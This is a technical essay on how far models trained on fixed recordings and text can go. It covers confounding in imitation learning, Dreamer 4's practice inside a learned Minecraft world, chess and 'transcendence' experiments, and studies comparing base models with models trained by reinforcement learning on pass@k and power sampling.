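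A better predictor wouldn't fix this. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because they assume the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on. One fix is to let the model act during training and have an informed expert show it the right choice each time. Ortega and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved when only recordings are available. If the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a different task.

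They also point out that the problem is often negligible. If the input makes the task clear, little remains hidden and the model's own output adds no false evidence. The problem also depends on whose actions were recorded. In Algorithm Distillation, which trains on the histories of learning programs, the recorded learner started with no more information about the task than its imitator. Its choices depended on what it had already tried, and the imitator's input included that history too.

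### Learning to experiment by watching experimenters

The same reasoning suggests that a passive learner could learn how to investigate, even though it can't infer every cause from its data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, partly in response to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations, whatever it optimises.

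In the main experiment, each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random pattern of causes. A player could push any variable sharply up or down and see how the others responded. After five pushes, the player was told to make one variable as large as possible. An expert program tested every variable in turn, worked out the pattern and then took the best action. A transformer was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

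Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on data covering 1,277 patterns of causes. They left out every pattern in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly, although the two could still be correlated. In the test episodes, D was either the main influence on E or on the path from that influence to E. To do well, the network had to run its own experiments, detect an effect it had never seen in training, and use it.

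The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than they matched those of simple shortcuts, such as repeating whatever had produced the largest value or following correlations. Networks that could only watch the variables before acting did much worse, so experimenting during the test was essential. Varied training was also essential. With 428 training patterns the network generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted.

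Copying the experiments was the easy part, because the expert always went through the variables in order. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network tested exactly those five, even when that combination of five had never appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested the language model Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text. In each game, the model earned a reward for choosing the object that was unique in the right respect, which could be colour, shape or texture. It could test which respect was right by changing an object, choosing it and seeing whether that earned a reward. Its prompt contained four example games in which the right respect was always one of two, say colour or shape, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could find it, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. For each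 condition, the researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts, using games in which the right respect was one of the two in the examples.

Lampinen and colleagues show that a learner trained only on recordings can acquire a general way of finding causes. They tested this in small worlds with a handful of possible experiments and no feedback loops, and they don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning.

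### Why text is not silent observation

The hospital records don't represent a language model's training text well, because they list treatments and outcomes but not why the doctors chose as they did. In a report of a clinical trial, the researchers explain that they assigned the drug at random. Random assignment removes the link between severity and treatment, so the result is evidence of what the drug causes. This is also true for someone who only reads the report, since the data in a paper "do not become observational if we read the paper rather than writing it", as Lampinen and colleagues put it.

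Much ordinary writing has the same structure. In a thread about a software fault, a programmer reports an error, changes one line, gets a different error, and explains what this rules out. A reader learns the effect of the change and also sees a failed attempt followed by a recovery, which a recording of flawless work would leave out. Explanations can also teach a learner which feature matters when the rest of the data doesn't show it. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which of the three mattered. When different objects were unique in different features, networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture.

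Text still has gaps. Writers leave out things they know, published accounts often skip failed attempts, and explanations can be wrong. A corpus also can't contain anyone's response to a mistake that only this model makes.

### Practice inside a learned world

A learner could fill some of those gaps by building a simulator from the recordings and practising in it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) with Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. The task was to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player first has to collect wood, make better and better tools, and smelt iron.

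The data consisted of 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, with their actions. Training had three stages:

1. A network with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. This is the world model.
2. The network also learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task had earned its reward.
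3. The system then practised. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions, the world model generated what would happen, and the reward predictor scored the result. Reinforcement learning adjusted the part that chooses actions and penalised it for straying too far from the imitated play. The world model itself stayed fixed.

Hafner and colleagues guarded against the kind of confusion the hospital records would cause. Players who are looking for diamonds find more of them, so a world model given the current task might predict diamonds just because the player wanted them. The researchers therefore kept information about the task out of the frame predictions, which could depend only on earlier events and the player's actions. They also trained those predictions on ordinary play rather than the selected successes, to avoid making them too optimistic.

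To check the world model, a human player tried to complete 16 small tasks inside it and succeeded at 14. In Oasis, the best earlier model tested, the player completed five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. People who start a wall usually finish it, so Oasis seems to have been predicting what usually comes next instead of what the action would cause.

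Hafner and colleagues then ran each system in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes in new random worlds. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each system obtained each item.

| System | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPT, OpenAI's earlier imitator | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the Gemma 3 vision-language model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
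| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of practice, because both systems used the same recordings and the same world model. Practice made little difference to success with the stone pickaxe but raised success with the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. The iron pickaxe is better evidence than the diamond result, which attracted more attention but amounts to seven episodes in 1,000. Watching contributed even more than practice, because learning to predict the video before imitating raised success with the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%.

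When Hafner and colleagues gave the world model the players' actions, such as key presses, for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its accuracy improved at least 85% as much as it would have with actions for all of them. This is encouraging for learning from ordinary video, where nobody has recorded the actions.

Dreamer 4 had help that a general learner wouldn't get. During the test, the researchers gave it a fixed list of items to pursue in order, so it didn't have to work out that diamonds require iron. The recordings also included players mining diamonds. Its world model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play and sometimes changed items in the player's inventory for no reason. Training in the real game remains a more reliable way to get diamonds. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy of the earlier Dreamer 3 trained this way found them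 within 100 million steps, without any human recordings, though it used simplified controls for crafting.

Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4's training offline because the system never interacted with the game while learning. Whether that label fits depends on whether the objection to offline training is about missing information or missing practice. Practising in the simulator added no information from outside the recordings, but it let the system learn from its own actions. Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that fixed recordings can support this kind of learning, but not that prediction alone is enough, since imitation with the same world model did worse.

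This kind of practice can correct an imitator's mistakes, because the world model simulates their consequences, but it can't correct errors in the world model itself. If none of the contractors had ever poured water on lava, the model's prediction of what happens would be a guess, and the system would learn to exploit that guess. The only way to check it would be to pour water on lava in the actual game.

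## Can a model become better than the people and programs in its data?

Even a learner that copies its recordings without drifting off course seems limited by the skill of whoever made them. In a 2020 online discussion of much larger GPT models, a commenter asked how a model trained on human text could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Another reader replied that image classifiers trained on human labels can become more consistent than people but not vastly better. The reader thought a GPT might go further by developing hidden superhuman abilities that reinforcement learning could then bring out. Specialists in imitation learning start closer to the commenter's view. They don't generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025).

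In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A model sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT to do this for large primes, but its loss would fall if it could. Similarly, a scientist only has to write down how an experiment turned out, while a model that predicts the results section well has to work out what would happen.

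*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the argument to Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of Mars without knowing the laws behind them. A model would predict Brahe's next entry better if it discovered those laws.

Yudkowsky also wrote that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and some commenters objected that being a human has no maximum score either. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended the narrower claim that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly, so training still rewards improvement beyond that level.

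### From the objective to the output

Even if a training objective doesn't limit a model to human level, training may not get the model past it. The Brahe example also illustrates this, since according to the same page, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Language models have long been better than people at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people predicted web text less well than even small models such as GPT-2-large, which was far worse than people at most other tasks. Stored knowledge may explain this result, as it may explain GPT-3's near-human loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that such models may still be poor at planning.

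A model can also have abilities that its output doesn't show. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small transformer to predict the text of 16 million human chess games. It won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. A likely reason is that random openings look like weak play, so the model predicted weak moves. Karvonen compared the model's activations in strong and weak players' games to find a direction that represents skill. Pushing the activations in that direction raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%. This is evidence of hidden skill but not of superhuman skill, since the average player in the training data was better than the model.

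The wording of a prompt could keep a model from using what it has learned in the same way. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model that has learned a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer knows about. If a user asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would give the astronomers' answer, because that is what usually follows such a question in its data. To get the better prediction, the user would have to start an observation record for that date and let the model complete it.

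### Cancelling errors

Suppose many chess players face the same choice between two moves, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 players and 98% of the time with 101. A model trained on all their games learns that players choose the better move 60% of the time. It will be right every time if it always picks the more likely move, but only 60% of the time if it picks moves in the same proportions as the players.

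Developers control this with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. In this example, the better move's probability is 60% at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of several equally represented experts can't beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. They then trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess chess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. The training text included the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

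Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have sharply reduced the chance of winning. On average, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move.

The method failed for the model trained on players rated up to 1500, which played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. Their measurements support this explanation but cover only common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that most players make. If 55% of players fall for the same trap, a model that always picks the most likely move falls for it every time.

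When sources make different mistakes, though, a model can learn the right answers even if each source is usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a collection of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing completed over 80% of the facts correctly. Each false answer came from only a few experts, so the true one was usually the most common.

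This is good evidence that a model can become better than its sources, but removing errors doesn't take it very far beyond them. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Joining parts of different recordings

A learner can sometimes find a plan that nobody followed from beginning to end. Suppose a navigation program has records of three drives:

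| Drive | Route | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Home to the bridge (10 minutes), then through town to the station (50 minutes) | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Mill to the bridge (10 minutes), then through the tunnel to the station (15 minutes) | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Home to the station by the ring road | 45 minutes |

The fastest way from home to the station is over the bridge and through the tunnel, but no driver took it. The program can find this route by giving each place a value, in this case the shortest remaining time to the station, and working backwards:

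1. At the station, the remaining time is 0.
2. From the bridge, the recorded roads take 50 and 15 minutes, so the value is 15.
3. From home, going to the bridge takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes and the ring road takes 45. The value is 25, and the program heads for the bridge.

The value of the bridge comes from the recorded trips of a driver who never started at home. Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to larger problems, using a network to estimate the values from recorded actions and rewards.

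A program that imitates whole drives from home would take 45 or 60 minutes. If it copied only the fastest one, it would still take 45. Asking it for a 25-minute drive wouldn't help, because no recorded drive from home was that fast. If it looked only at its current location and copied each choice recorded there equally often, it would take the best route a quarter of the time, by luck.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated point that had to get around a wall. Some recordings led from the start to the top of the area, and others from the left side to the goal. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the history and a total reward to aim for, always continued to the top, because every recording from the start did. A simpler imitator that ignored the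 history did almost as well as the value-based methods until the researchers added recordings that led away from the goal. One of the value-based methods also struggled with those recordings.

More recent work combines the two approaches. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) improves an imitator's ability to join recordings by having it estimate the chance of reaching a goal, which is in effect a value, and aim for the highest estimate.

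Joining recordings is harder when they don't meet at exactly the same point, as in most robot tasks. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learned values are often accurate enough near the training data to bridge small gaps, but the resulting policy may still stay too close to the recorded actions.

The size of the network may matter more than the training method. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then tested them on moves between diagonal quarters. The agents learned to estimate values either from the outcomes of whole attempts or by passing values back step by step. In this and a related task, enlarging the network that estimates values helped more than using the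 step-by-step method. However, the diagonal task became much harder as the number of boxes grew. The agents also practised during training, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning from fixed recordings.

### Combining what different authors know

Text rarely comes with rewards, but the people who write it know different things. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This works even when everyone else shares a misconception, as long as the people who know better write more about the subject. Cunningham says it backfires with astrology, because astrologers write the most about it.

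A model that learns from specialists this way can know more than any one of them, but on each subject it only matches the relevant specialist. To do better, it has to combine their knowledge. Suppose one author knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can say which river runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model could by combining the two facts.

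Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on separate facts of this kind, plus 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single expert. The model answered 34% of questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Naming the town splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

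Even 60% is low for a model that knew almost all the separate facts. A model can therefore fail to combine facts that are in its corpus, though larger models trained on more varied examples may do better. In 2023, Cunningham couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model could answer reliably but no human could.

### Chess without search

Ordinary text also lacks a strong teacher's judgement of every choice. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) tested how much a model can learn from such judgements. They took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and had the Stockfish 16 engine estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken about 8,900 days without parallel computation.

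A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scored every legal move and chose the best, without the search through possible continuations that chess programs normally use. Against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It therefore played far better than most of the people whose games were in its data, but not as well as the program that made the estimates.

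| Player | Searches ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's labels | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The tournament ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895. The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of only about 9% in games between them. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, learned by playing itself. Its network was stronger than the transformer even without search, but its design is also specialised for chess, so self-play may not explain the whole difference.

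A smaller transformer solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained to predict the value of every move, but 65.7% when trained to imitate only Stockfish's best move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the number of labels, since a typical position has about thirty legal moves, each with its own label. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move didn't help the smaller model, which suggests that its performance was limited by the model itself rather than by Stockfish.

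How the training program encodes Stockfish's estimates also matters. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that a transformer could match AlphaZero on the puzzles when the program spread each label over neighbouring values instead of assigning it to one. Ruoss and colleagues used this encoding too, and their transformer still fell short of Stockfish. They don't know whether a larger model would catch up, and they think this method is unlikely to significantly outperform its teacher.

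### What the data has to contain

These ways of improving on a source make different demands on a dataset:

| Method | What the data must contain | Is ordinary text enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling errors | Many answers to similar questions, with different mistakes | Yes |
| Drawing on specialists | Authors who write mostly about what they know | Yes |
| Combining facts | Related facts from different authors, and examples of combining facts | Yes |
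| Joining recordings | Overlapping situations, and rewards or goals | Only if it records how things turned out |
| Learning from a stronger program | The program's choices or judgements | No, it needs expert labels |

Text sometimes records outcomes, such as how a chess game ended or whether a software fix worked. A model can learn from these records which actions tend to succeed, but predicting the next token doesn't make it choose those actions. A developer has to add a step that does this, as Hafner and colleagues did when they trained Dreamer 4 to choose actions with high predicted rewards.

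Researchers are also trying to infer the quality of demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise and tests it on data where as few as 5% of a demonstrator's choices are optimal. But the researchers set one of the method's parameters to the average share of optimal choices, which a developer working with web text wouldn't know.

Abreu and colleagues note that their classification leaves out the discovery of skills that no source had. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence of discovery than any of these experiments, but the models that produced them had also learned from practice.

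## How much of today's ability comes from fixed data, and how much from practice?

The leading models of 2026 started as base models, trained only to predict a corpus of text. They then practised, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Many developers add a stage in between, called mid-training, in which the model still predicts text, but the text is closer to the tasks it will practise on.

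The performance of a model that has learned from fixed data and practice reflects both. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by comparing practised models with the base models they started from, and by building small models whose whole training history they control.

### One round of practice

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe a fairly typical small run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and updated it 200 times with GRPO, the standard method for this work. One update has four steps:

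1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems, 8,192 in all. Each answer includes its reasoning and can run to 16,384 tokens.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nothing grades the reasoning.
3. For each problem, the program compares each reward with the average for its group of 16. If 4 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.
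4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A cap keeps a single update from changing these probabilities very far.

If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often with hard problems. When a model has a 2% chance of success per try, 72% of its groups of 16 contain no right answer. When the chance is one in 10,000, only about one group in 600 contains a right answer. So practice works only if the model already succeeds now and then, and at the start those successes have to come from what it learned by prediction.

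### What a base model can do in many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether practice lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 99% over 256 attempts.

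Practice can therefore raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Here is a made-up example with ten problems:

| | Chance of success per try | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2% on all ten | 2% | 99% |
| After practice | 90% on six, 0% on four | 54% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each base model with versions that had practised on mathematics, programming or problems with pictures. The practised versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a set of mathematics questions called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its practised version did, given 128 tries. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose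 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On a hard mathematics contest, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its practised version could. Yue and colleagues concluded that practice makes a model quicker to find answers it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

I think guessing explains little of this result, although a model with hundreds of tries can get some answers right by chance. Answers in the AIME, the American contest that supplied some of the hardest problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to AIME problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Six is a small number, but the same pattern appeared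 in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

Pass@k also counts a base model's right answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. If only one of 256 attempts is right, it is useful only to someone who can check them all. Good tests make that possible for a program, but most work has no similar way to check answers.

### Evidence that practice reaches further

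Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. They reported that ProRL, an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, had widened the range of problems a model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base model on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On the ordinary version, the base model solved 14% of problems with one try and 100% with 64, so practice had only made it more reliable. On a version with 20 points, the base model solved none on its first try and 0.1% with four tries, while the ProRL model solved 88% on its first try, so practice had done more than make existing successes a little more frequent.

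*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new, because too much training lowers it either way. The researchers followed the problems that a base model had failed all 256 times. During training, the model began solving some of these but stopped solving some other problems. When they updated the model using only the hardest group of problems, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of success per try has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256.

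Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of practice depends on the task. On most of their mathematics tests, practice lowered pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, practising on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the effect of practice on one programming test.

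They also sorted the answers to 240 questions by strategy. The practised model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used one that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, the base model compared every pair of positions in every answer, while 11 of the practised model's 16 answers used binary search, a much faster method. The base model may still have been able to use these strategies, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing how often a model uses the strategies it already has can raise or lower pass@k, so a rise or fall in pass@k doesn't establish whether practice creates new ones.

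In theory, the starting model also limits what practice can achieve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that standard training can't reach an output to which the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero. This limit matters little for language models, because they give every token some probability, however small. What they learn from practice depends more on whether a success turns up during training, which in turn depends on the model, the tasks and how long the training lasts.

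### How much sampling alone can recover

If practice mostly makes good answers more likely, a developer might get the same effect by choosing more carefully among the base model's answers. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without any training or answer checker. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more likely.

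Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can give three complete answers. One starts with step A and has a probability of 40%, and the other two start with step B and have a probability of 30% each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises that to 84%. Power sampling compares 0.4^4 for A with 0.3^4 + 0.3^4 for B, and picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

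Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after that point and decides whether to keep the new version, mainly by comparing how likely the model finds each one. With Karan and Du's settings, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. They compared it with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

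| Method | Contest mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling from the base model recovered 87% of the gain from practice in mathematics. It also did better than the practised model in programming, which the practised model had not trained on. Low temperature alone recovered about two thirds of the gain in mathematics, so part of the apparent benefit of practice came from comparing the practised model with a carelessly sampled base model.

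The result is weaker on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on AIME problems with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and found no consistent improvement over taking the most likely token each time. On MATH500, power sampling added only two to four points, and models trained through practice stayed 8 to 12 points ahead. The paper's ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less for power sampling to add.

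They then looked for the decisions that practice had changed. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single try, and its practised version solved 19.3%. In a hybrid, the base model wrote the text, but the practised model chose the next token wherever the two disagreed about which was most likely. The practised model chose about 4% of the tokens, and the hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems, achieving nine tenths of the gain from practice. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the practised model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

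A single word recovers a third of the gain, which supports the view that the base model already had much of the ability. The other choices are harder to explain this way, because replacing them with the base model's own likeliest tokens recovered much less, as did inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule. A few choices can also change everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the practised model 61.4%, so the practised model had lost some useful variety that the base model still had.

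### Models with a known history

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in the corpora of models like Qwen, so a skill that seems to come from practice may have come from the training text. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made their own corpus for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each needing between 2 and 10 operations. They then had the models practise on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as right only if every step was right.

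On problems as long as those in the corpus, practice raised success on the first try but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries. This is consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Practising on problems that were too hard did not produce this gain. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence", and argue that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different levels of difficulty.

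They also varied the corpus while keeping the practice the same. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When examples from one setting made up none of the corpus, or only 0.1%, practice failed to carry the skill over to that setting. At 1%, practice carried it to problems needing 20 operations, even though the recorded examples needed only two. A small amount of the right recorded data can therefore determine whether practice carries a skill to a new setting. With the same total computing power, mid-training (more prediction) followed by practice did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than practice alone.

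Other controlled experiments test whether practice can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. A model might know how to rotate a string of letters and how to shift each letter along the alphabet, but not how to do one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations, which they count as new skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this with a small transformer that had learned simple rules for rewriting symbols. After practice with only a right-or-wrong reward, it solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more tries. Training only on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

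*Select and Improve* and several similar studies found that practice can't always start from separate skills:

- In *Select and Improve* (2026), practice extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them, practice brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately.
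- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested questions that combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. Practice produced the combined skill only in models that could already use both sources separately.
- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Practice alone left them below 3%. After supervised training on combinations, they reached about 40%, and practice then raised this to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, the scores were 48% and 61%.

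These results conflict over whether a model needs to see any combinations first. The difference may come from how often the model succeeds by luck at the beginning, since a chain of two steps is much easier to stumble on than a chain of four. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), several reinforcement learning methods failed completely at finding routes through a network with ten branches, where the model started with no successes. Mixing in easier networks helped, but changing the methods' settings didn't.

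Researchers have examined models' internals for a more direct answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link with reasoning early in practice but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that practice changed what a model wrote but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two findings are compatible, because a model could learn to act on a signal it already had while also developing some new ones.

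Bringing out an ability also becomes harder to distinguish from creating one as tasks get longer. Suppose a base model makes the right choice 90% of the time at each important step, and practice raises this to 99%. On a task with one step, the base model looks almost as capable. On a task with 100 steps, its chance of getting them all right is about one in 38,000, against 37% for the practised model. With 1,000 steps, the practised model would succeed about once in 23,000 tries, and the base model would need more tries than anyone could ever run. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how practice could enable a model to complete a long proof without adding anything new at any single step.

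According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), when a model practises on a given set of tasks with more computing power, its success rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off towards a ceiling. The researchers measured this on problems similar to the training set, so we can infer little from it about what practice on harder or more varied tasks would add.

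### Learning from another model's practice

A model can also benefit from another model's practice. A developer records the reasoning of a model that has practised, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and trains a second model to predict that text. The second model's training is offline, as GPT-3's was.

Yue and colleagues tested one such student, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The student did better than the original Qwen model at every number of tries, even the large numbers where models that had practised fell behind the original. So recorded text can give a model abilities that it didn't get from its first corpus, and in this comparison prediction widened the range of problems a model could solve more than practice did. But the comparison is uneven, because the student had a stronger teacher and the practising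 models had only a checker.

Training on recorded solutions can also weaken a model's other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 recorded solutions from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had learned through practice. One, Google's Gemma 3, got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. The other, from the same family as Qwen3-32B, also lost ability in many areas, although on a hard set of science questions it did better than the models that had practised. They suggest that imitation reinforces only the strategies in the recordings, while practice strengthens any strategy that works and so keeps more of what the model already knew.

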